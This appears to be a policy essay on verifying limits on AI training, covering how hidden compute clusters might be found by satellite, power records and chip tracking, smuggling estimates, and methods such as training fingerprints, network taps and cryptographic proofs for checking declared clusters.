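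| China's missile silos | About 300 apparent silos in three fields | About a year, until 2021 | Private analysts with commercial satellite images | Under construction |

The largest of these programmes, the Soviet one, stayed hidden for longest. Many of its institutes appeared to do ordinary medical and agricultural research, so their size did not reveal their purpose. When anthrax from a military site killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States suspected a weapons programme, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A detailed inside account came only when someone defected. Resemblance to lawful work seems to matter at least as much as size in whether a programme stays secret. This is worrying for AI because a secret training site could look like any other data centre.

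Iraq hid its uranium enrichment from inspectors who were already in the country. They checked the sites and materials that Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong. Elsewhere, Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, much as the Americans had done at Oak Ridge. Most experts did not expect this because they considered the method obsolete. Inspectors who look only for the most efficient way to break a rule may miss a state that uses a less efficient one.

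The Chinese silos were much easier to recognise. China covered each building site with a shelter, often an inflatable dome about the size of a football pitch. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* explains that the shelters kept out the cold and sandstorms and hid the work from satellites. But analysts had already seen similar shelters at a missile training area, so they found the new sites by looking for them. The first structures at one field, near Yumen, went up between March and October 2020, and private analysts reported the first field in June 2021.

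Even then, the analysts could not be sure what the silos were for. After builders had removed more than 40 of the shelters, the Federation of American Scientists was increasingly confident that they had covered silos, but it still called the silos "apparent" and did not know how many would ever hold missiles. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that US Strategic Command all but confirmed the discovery and had probably known about the silos long before. It adds that China may have wanted outsiders to find them, so that rivals would have to guess which ones held missiles.

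In five of the six cases, insiders or intelligence agencies were mainly responsible for the detection. Commercial satellites were decisive only for the silos, which stand in open desert in a regular pattern. Satellites may be becoming more important, since one company told customers in 2021 that it photographed all the land on Earth every day. But *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) observes that detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's programme, for example, led to an agreement that gave inspectors broader access in countries that accepted it. A new monitoring body for AI would start without such lessons and might learn them from its first failure.

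### Whether discovery comes in time

Several programmes were exposed before they had produced what their governments wanted. Natanz and Fordow were still under construction, and Israel bombed the Syrian reactor before it could make plutonium. Foreign governments had time to act because each programme needed years to go from a building site to a weapon.

An AI project might move faster. The first processors at Colossus 2 came online about eight months after builders began clearing the land, and 30,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. A state that already had the chips might therefore go from empty land to a finished model in about 11 months. Of the programmes in the table, only the silos were discovered about that quickly. A state that used an existing building could need less time.

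The 11 months do not include the time needed to obtain chips, which could be years if chip tracking worked well. A secret builder would also have to avoid the open contracts and rapid deliveries that helped the owner of Colossus 2. But historical averages may still overstate how well monitoring works, because detection after three years can be early for a nuclear plant but would probably be late for an AI cluster.

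### Programmes that nobody found

The known cases also overstate the chance of discovery. Suppose states had run ten secret programmes and outsiders had found six. The historical record would contain only those six, so the discovery rate would appear to be 100% rather than 60%. The known cases also understate how long discovery takes, because a programme that has stayed hidden for 30 years does not raise the average until somebody finds it.

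This is less of a problem for the very largest programmes. A project with half a million workers is very unlikely to remain unknown for decades after they have gone home, governments have changed and archives have opened. But a project with a few hundred staff and one building could leave few traces. Seborer's role took more than 70 years to become public, and the Department of Energy lists several other Manhattan Project spies who remain unidentified.

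Intelligence agencies may find a programme and say nothing, to protect their sources or avoid a confrontation, so their true success rate could be higher than the public cases suggest. Programmes that were never discovered are also missing from the record, which has the opposite effect of making the success rate look too high. With both gaps, nobody can calculate a reliable probability of detection from this history.

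### Chips compared with uranium

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack, because making bomb material requires unusual factories and often releases substances that sensors can detect. Allison and Herzog point out that the final assembly of a weapon is much harder to observe because it can happen in a small laboratory, so monitors concentrate on the material. Chips emit no radiation, and inspectors could not tell a forbidden training run from a lawful business by its heat or electricity use.

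The supply of uranium is a closer parallel to the supply of AI chips. After the war, the United States and Britain tried to control the world's best uranium ore, and their intelligence agencies watched for purchases of equipment and materials. The Soviets got round the shortage by using poorer ore to make plutonium, with help from stolen designs. A country that cannot buy the best AI chips could likewise build with worse ones, as Huawei has done at Horinger.

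Purchases can also reveal what a project is for. According to Lowenhaupt, American agents identified about $3 million of goods that Soviet buyers in the United States had apparently bought for the atomic project. In the early 1950s, the CIA traced orders for several million square feet of fine nickel mesh a year. The mesh's specifications matched only one likely use in an atomic programme, separating uranium. But the Soviets sometimes changed their ordering system just as analysts had learned to interpret it. An analyst could infer less from an order for 30,000 AI chips than from the mesh orders, because the chips have many lawful uses. The chip order would be more revealing if an agreement required every buyer to register and the chips then disappeared.

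The strongest similarity may be that both kinds of project depend on scarce specialists. Western intelligence could follow the Soviet project partly because it already knew the names and specialities of the German scientists who had gone to the Soviet Union. Leading AI researchers are also well known, and colleagues would notice if a group of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town. Like whistleblowing, this clue will become weaker if AI systems take over more of the research.

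The greatest difference from a nuclear weapons programme is that AI training needs no test explosion. American analysts might have gone on expecting the first Soviet bomb in 1953 if the Soviets had not tested one. The owner of a secret AI model could test and use it inside the same building, leaving no debris for an aircraft to collect. Monitors would probably have to find the project earlier, while its owner was still gathering chips, power and staff.

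## Whether a hidden training cluster would be found

Insiders and intelligence agencies exposed most of the secret weapons programmes that are now public, but a monitoring body could not rely on an informant and would also have to search. It could look for buildings that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, or it could count the chips that factories have sold and look for any that are missing. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a cluster can be before these methods fail, and concluded that the search for hidden sites would fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of declared clusters did.

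### What a site looks like at each size

Cooling equipment is usually the clearest outward sign of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how it differs at smaller sites.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW. It can fit in a small building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs tall cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers. Such towers make economic sense only above 5–10 MW, so most of them serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An analyst who saw a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would have good reason to investigate.

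A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and typically has air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 draws about 100 kW and fits inside a 12-metre container. Its outdoor units look like the air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings, so a satellite image would show nothing unusual.

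Electricity records also become less useful as clusters get smaller. AI chips draw power at a steady rate, while most commercial buildings use much more at some times of day than at others. A utility could pick out a steady load of 10 MW, and fairly few sites would match it. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that 335–1,325 data centres worldwide are above that size, though their estimate probably misses some in China and some that companies run for themselves. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137, some as large as 500 MW. For a 100 kW cluster, the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of comparable size.

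A smaller site is harder to recognise and has more lookalikes. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, inspectors would make about ten wasted visits when screening 1,000 candidates and about 10,000 when screening a million, even if the method never missed a hidden site.

Many of these methods also need permission. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a site from the side, but a state can close its airspace. Electricity records have to come from the utility, which the suspected state may own, and they may miss a site that generates its own power. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help with underground sites, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Internet traffic reveals little, because most of the data in a training run moves between chips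 inside the site.

Most of the physical searching in an unwilling state would therefore depend on satellites. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $144 million. A government with its own satellites could avoid that bill, but its analysts would still have far too many images to examine by eye.

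### One test of automatic detection

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested whether software could find data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, his 2025 classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable. A classifier that could find half of all small data centres would miss all four about 6% of the time. The test sample also contained no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size below which detection starts to fail could lie anywhere in that range.

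The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites of that size were in the sample. If there were 20, a classifier that normally misses one in ten would still have a 12% chance of finding them all. The paper also gives no false alarm rate. A program that flagged every large building would find every large data centre, but it would be little help to inspectors.

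Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis. They treat it as evidence that sites of that size can be detected, and accept that more effort might find smaller ones.

Other analysts' experience suggests that larger sites can also be hard to identify. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on data centres of at least 50–100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or stand in city centres. Its analysts need images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or finer, and still sharper ones to make out the small fans on air-cooled chillers. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, out of view.

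Some large data centres lack the usual signs even though nobody is hiding them. The *Methodology* for Epoch AI's catalogue of sites notes that Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips give off more heat in the same space.

The amount of compute that fits within a 10 MW limit also depends on the hardware. A 10 MW site could hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, but only about 4,800 with hardware like that at Horinger. As chips become more efficient, sites too small to recognise will be able to hold more compute.

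### How Epoch AI finds data centres

Epoch AI usually starts its search for data centres with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases, which its analysts use to work out roughly where to look. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. They then searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. On another occasion, while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

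The analysts distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. They then search for permits. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so an American owner normally needs an air-quality permit for them, and the application may list the generators' number and power, the address and the planned buildings.

The analysts estimate a site's power from the type, number and size of its cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

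Koopmanschap and Barten's paper reports that Epoch AI had traced 15% of the world's AI chips to identified sites, a figure that dates from November 2025 according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute (90% range 30–79%). A small research group roughly tripled its coverage in about a year, so the low starting figure mostly reflected how new the project was.

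Most of the missing compute is probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch AI has not yet catalogued. It gives priority to the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. When the catalogue contained 96 sites, Epoch AI put their combined IT power at 15.1 GW, an average of about 157 MW each. Its success in finding sites of that size is weak evidence of whether a search would find one of 10 MW.

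An official monitoring body would have some advantages over Epoch AI. Owners would have declared their clusters, so inspectors would have reason to visit any data centre missing from the list, without first working out who used it or for what. But Epoch AI depends heavily on permits, press reports and company statements. A government hiding its own cluster would control many of the permits and might be able to keep the project out of the press.

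### When the owner wants to hide

Deliberate hiding makes every estimate less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but they cannot confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The largest known AI data centre in September 2024 was at the upper end of that range.

The range is a judgement, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that researchers have not studied concealment enough. The range also leaves out whatever intelligence agencies can do in secret, which may be considerably more than a research group can do with commercial images. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that these agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' help, so it presumably considers their present methods inadequate.

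Small sites also need fewer staff and contractors, so fewer people could report them.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

A monitoring body that cannot find every building could still work out how many chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The total was 20.2 million, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to buyers in China, whom Epoch AI counts as a group. The remaining 3.36 million or so belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. (Koopmanschap and Barten call these figures chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents.)

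At that time, analysts had a good idea of who owned about 78% of the world's AI compute, but had traced only 15% of it to particular sites.

"Traced" here means that ownership was estimated from financial data, not that anybody followed each chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data starts with the chipmakers' revenue. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide this among the customers, attributing about 21% of the revenue to Microsoft, for example. It then checks whether the results fit what Microsoft and Meta say they have spent on equipment and buildings.

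This method works because a few large companies buy most of the chips and publish their accounts. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But it is too imprecise to rule out a hidden cluster. A 1% error in the world total would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000 each.

The accounts also show who bought the chips, but not where they are or who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts compute rented by an AI developer under the cloud company that owns it. It also counts chips when the chipmaker delivers them to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so a chip can be counted weeks or months before it runs in a data centre.

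Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. With hardware like that at Colossus 2, a cluster that size would need about 850 MW, not counting cooling, and would almost certainly be visible in satellite images. Analysts can therefore use chip counts to estimate the most compute that could be missing, and satellite images to estimate how much of it could be in one place.

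Chip tracking by governments would be much more accurate than Epoch AI's estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would be enough for new chips, because a secret factory for the most advanced ones is not feasible today. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Engineers have proposed chips that confirm their approximate location with a secret digital key. This would reduce the need for visits, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip report a false location.

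None of this would recover chips that went missing before the register began.

### What smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. Smuggling is the best available test of how well governments can track chips that someone wants to divert. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute.

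Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these chips come from one case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to China through another company. Another 111,000 come from Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

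Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling had gone undetected. It assumed that the known cases were about a quarter of the total, with a possible range of 10% to 80%. The central guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. After adjusting for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, Epoch AI arrived at 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method starts with the dealers who sell restricted chips inside China. Reporters found 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for each dealer's sales, added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers, and got 700,000.

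The two results agree fairly well, but each depends on a guess about sales that nobody observed. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk, are broadly similar, but the estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the Center's estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

Trade records can confirm particular smuggling routes but may reveal only a small share of the chips smuggled. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or roughly 450 chips at $30,000 each. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Together, these roughly 500 chips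 are less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling.

US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. They tracked only selected shipments under investigation, so trackers on this scale could expose a smuggling network but not account for millions of chips.

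Detection may also come late. Epoch AI notes that the US government decided to hold Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary long before an indictment made the case public. Catching a smuggler can reveal years of earlier deliveries, which helps investigators count the missing chips, but someone may already have used them.

Dealers have sold many of the smuggled chips in small lots, probably to businesses that want ordinary computing capacity, so the chips are not evidence of a huge hidden cluster. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model would have to gather enough of them in one place, which would create new witnesses and records.

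### How much a prepared state could divert

An agreement would give states a new reason to hold back chips, and they might start before signing it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China, if it began a year in advance, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute under Plan A without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% range and assumes that both sides work competently.

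In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and China would secretly have between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them, or about 0.1% to 1.4%. The project's median estimate was 1.5 million, and one branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000. The same percentages of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would be about 20,000 to 280,000. Even 20,000 is twice the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find a site that nobody is hiding.

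The word "unambiguous" in this estimate means that the United States might notice missing chips, or suspect a particular building, and still be unable to prove anything. The range also covers only what China could divert by the start of the agreement, not whether the project would stay hidden afterwards. One of the scenario's authors thinks monitors would very likely eventually find a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but is less sure without new technology such as reliable lie detectors.

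Past smuggling suggests that Plan A's range may be optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world's AI compute, more than twice the top of that range. Excluding the roughly 280,000 in the public allegations leaves about 380,000, which is still 1.9%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, because the United States has had to enforce its export rules without China's help, whereas both governments would enforce Plan A's controls. But those controls would have to work much better than the present ones from the start. China would also enter the agreement with hundreds of thousands of smuggled H100-equivalents, and American officials would not know exactly where they were.

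### What a hidden cluster could train

How much an undetected cluster matters depends on what it could train before anyone found it. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million H100-days. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need about 290 days for that run, and almost eight years for a run of 10^27 FLOP. The table gives the times for other sizes.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
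|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 7.9 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

The times in the table assume 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. If utilisation stayed at 40%, using 8-bit arithmetic would halve the times, and 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

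A larger cluster is easier to see but can finish the same training run sooner, so it needs to stay hidden for less time. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding any site. They would have about a 63% chance of finding a cluster of 10,000 chips during a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about a 10% chance of finding one of 100,000 chips, which would finish in a month. To be as likely to find the larger cluster, they would need a 63% chance of finding it in that month. In practice, inspectors would have more time, because the owner would first have to gather the chips and prepare a building.

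Whether satellites are good enough therefore depends largely on the compute threshold. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A cluster just too small for satellites to find would need four to eight years to reach that limit, and would probably be obsolete before it finished. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have less than a year to find it. These margins would shrink if owners could train one model across several small sites, or if better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

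The two proposals would also limit a cluster's speed, whatever it is used for. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is close to the smallest size that Clymer's test suggests satellites can reliably find. It would also require a licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s. *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. Satellites might help to enforce the bans, but they could do little to find clusters operating without a required licence.

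The 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement would be the hardest to enforce by searching for buildings. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the limit in a month. A cluster of 100 would fit in a shipping container and could reach it in less than a year. Inspectors would have to rely on informants and on an almost complete count of the world's chips.

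## Whether inspectors can tell what a known cluster is doing

When an owner declares a cluster, inspectors learn where the chips are but not what they are computing. Most proposals would let lawful work continue, so inspectors need a way to tell it from a forbidden training run. They could start using some methods almost immediately, but those prove little, and the methods that could prove much more exist only as designs.

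### Fingerprints of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a scheme that many later proposals build on. Each chip in a large training run holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would briefly freeze it, copy the weights in its memory, and calculate a hash of them, which is a short code that changes if the data changes even slightly. The owner would keep the copy of the weights, and the hash would go into storage that the owner cannot alter.

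The owner would also keep a training record of the run's settings, the training data in order, and the weights saved along the way. Inspectors would later pick chips at random from a register, confirm their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the owner would have to produce a training record that leads to the same weights. A false record should fail this test, because another training history is extremely unlikely to produce the same millions or billions of numbers. Inspectors can then use the verified record to check whether the run's compute and data complied with the rules.

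Shavit wants inspectors to handle the chips because a state with unlimited access to its own hardware can probably defeat the security features, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide. An owner who did not want foreigners in the building could remove the storage from a server and send the rest to a neutral site.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to check every chip, because a large run leaves fingerprints on many of them. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Fingerprints from before the run passes the limit prove nothing, so Shavit calculates the chance of catching an owner who continues to twice the limit. If the owner spreads the forbidden half of the run over a year, and the chips work at full speed:

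- the forbidden half takes about 115,000 H100-days, or 314 chips for a year;
- a chip picked at random has a 0.314% chance of being one of the 314;
- if each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month;
- each check therefore has about a 0.298% chance of finding evidence;
- the chance that n checks all miss is (1 − 0.00298)^n, which falls to 10% when n is about 771.

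Inspectors would therefore have a 90% chance of catching the owner if they checked 771 chips a year, or about 64 a month. Finishing faster would not help the owner much, because doing the forbidden half in a month would take about 12 times as many chips, and that month's 64 checks would still have a 90% chance of finding one. At 40% utilisation, the owner would need 785 chips to do it over a year, and about 310 checks would give inspectors the same 90% chance.

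The table gives Shavit's results for other limits.

| Limit (FLOP) | Checks a year if the owner has 100,000 H100s | Checks a year if the owner has 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of checks needed rises in proportion to the number of chips the owner has and falls as the limit rises. By the same formula, enforcing the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement on an owner with 100,000 H100s would take about 7,600 checks a year, or about one for every 13 chips.

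Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to enforce a limit of about 10^25 FLOP worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would make about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was about two-thirds of the amount he assumed, so the estimate is still a reasonable guide. But it covers only the chips on the register, and it assumes that one fingerprint is enough to show what a chip was doing.

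For now, the scheme would also have to exempt some chips, which leaves a gap that sampling cannot close. People use AI chips for other heavy computing, such as climate models, and Shavit knows of no simple way for a chip to detect that it is training a model. Until someone finds one, inspectors could vouch only for the chips that are not exempt.

### Rerunning part of the work

Inspectors can test a training record by recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the training. Rerunning all of it would take as much compute as the original run. For each sampled interval between saved versions of the weights, a checking cluster starts from the earlier version, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later one. If an owner has forged 1% of the intervals, checking 230 at random gives about a 90% chance of including at least one forged interval (1 − 0.99^230).

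A successful check does not show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still need a full account of the cluster's chip time.

Large computations do not repeat exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. A machine that kept only three significant figures would compute (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and the small differences build up over many training steps. Inspectors could accept any result that is close enough, but a wide margin makes forgery easier and a narrow one causes false alarms.

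*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* offers a partial solution for customers who pay a company to train a model. The company logs how its chips rounded numbers, and an auditor repeats the training with the same rounding. Both take fingerprints of the weights at each stage, so the first mismatch shows where the two runs diverged. However, the auditor needs the customer's training data and the company's model design, and rival governments would be reluctant to hand over either.

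Forged records are a harder problem. Shavit's test adapts an earlier method for proving who trained a model, and other researchers have since found ways to fool that method. A state might use more compute on a forgery than on the forbidden run. Shavit leaves a reliable test as an open problem, but notes that inspectors have an advantage because the owner must hand over the record without knowing which tests the inspectors will use, and inspectors can keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

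Inspectors could also require owners to register their settings and data before a run begins, which would make forgery much harder. This works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, because the model produces some of the training data during the run. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of training.

Recomputation also has running costs. The owner has to keep every saved version of the model until inspectors have finished, and each version of a large model may take up terabytes. Shavit thinks owners would accept an extra 1% on the cost of training much more readily than an extra 20%.

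### Network taps

A network tap collects evidence from the cables, so it can work with existing chips. The most detailed recent design is in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which Oxford's AI governance centre published in April. In this design, a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would calculate hashes of all the data going in or out and send only the hashes to the inspectors.

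The owner would store the data. Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes at random, and the owner would have to enter the matching data into a sealed checking facility. If the owner entered different data, its hashes would not match the ones the inspectors chose. The facility could then rerun the declared work and report whether the declared inputs gave the recorded outputs.

Much of the design deals with distrust between the two sides. The owner fears that the device will leak secrets, so a simple glass splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors. The inspectors fear that the owner will hide messages in ordinary traffic. The device therefore overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a message and evens out the timing. Both sides help generate the random numbers it needs for this, so neither can control them. Neither side has to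 trust a computer chip supplied by the other.

A tap at the edge of a site records what enters and leaves but not what happens inside. Cankaya and colleagues say such a tap would not directly prevent a hidden training run but would make it very hard to get the results out. An owner might still use a forbidden model inside the building. If that model's answers went out over the tapped cables, inspectors who reran the declared model should get different answers. Cankaya and colleagues also plan taps on the cables between chips, which would record more of the calculation itself. Both arrangements need guards, because an unrecorded cable or radio link would defeat them.

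The owner would have to store a lot of data. A single link of 100 gigabits per second, a common speed at the edge of a data centre, can carry about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of the device in a few months, spending comparatively little on parts.

One of them, Cankaya, sketches a complete system around such taps in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which would be $300 for a $30,000 H100. It should also be installable within weeks or months, so the design uses parts that manufacturers already make. Cankaya argues that a total FLOP count for each model, or the share of compute used for training, would reveal too little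 to catch a determined state. The system would therefore collect evidence of every calculation that a model performs. This would let inspectors check compliance with many different rules, but it would also mean more data to store and more secrets to protect.

### Features inside the chip

The chip itself would make Shavit's fingerprints, so they would come from a hardware-enabled mechanism. Nvidia set a modest precedent for controlling chips this way when it used their built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its products.

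Companies already sell chips with some of the necessary features. Nvidia's confidential computing creates a protected area in which a chip runs only approved code and hides the data from the machine's owner. In August, OPAQUE (2026), which sells such protection, announced a standard format for hardware-backed records of which software ran and which rules applied to it. These records could help a bank or a hospital that trusts the chipmaker, but Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust commercial suppliers.

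Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger version, in which a separate secure processor sits beside each AI chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared task, or control which other chips it communicates with. A sealed enclosure around the processor and chip would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one form of this design in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

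A secure processor would reveal few secrets to inspectors, because it could check the memory on the spot and report only the result. But both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it at the factory. Shavit suggests publishing the designs of the security components so that each side can look for hidden flaws. A published design does not show that a particular chip follows it, however, which is one reason Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid shared chips.

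### Proof that a model gave a reply

Cryptography may offer a way to check a computation without rerunning it or trusting the hardware. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. A company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It then sends a reply with a zkSNARK, a type of short cryptographic proof that reveals none of the secret data behind it. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the check fails if a different model wrote the reply.

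Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 GPU can produce proofs for about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The fingerprint takes about 39 minutes to prepare and is enough for roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds.

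Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary software needs to process the same text, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. FlashProve is still much faster than VerInf, an earlier system. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

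Inspectors could also reduce the computation needed by sampling. If the owner registered every reply and inspectors then asked for proofs of one in 10,000, the proofs would add less than 1% to the owner's chip time. Cankaya's system would replace recomputation with such proofs if they become practical.

For now, FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, much less than a long conversation. It works only with models that use a small part of their weights for each token, and it hides the weights but not the model's general design. It also needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and no randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version exactly matched what the provable version would have written. A company would therefore have to serve the provable version to its customers. Anthropic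 has released the code as a research project that it does not maintain, and has announced no plans to use it in its own products.

FlashProve does not verify training. A proof that a cluster gave one lawful reply does not show what its other chips were doing, or what the same chip did a minute later. FlashProve also does not cover the steps in which a training program works out how each error depends on the weights and then changes the weights. After each change, the old fingerprint no longer matches the weights. At 39 minutes per fingerprint, preparing a new one for each of 100,000 updates would by itself take more than seven years on the same hardware.

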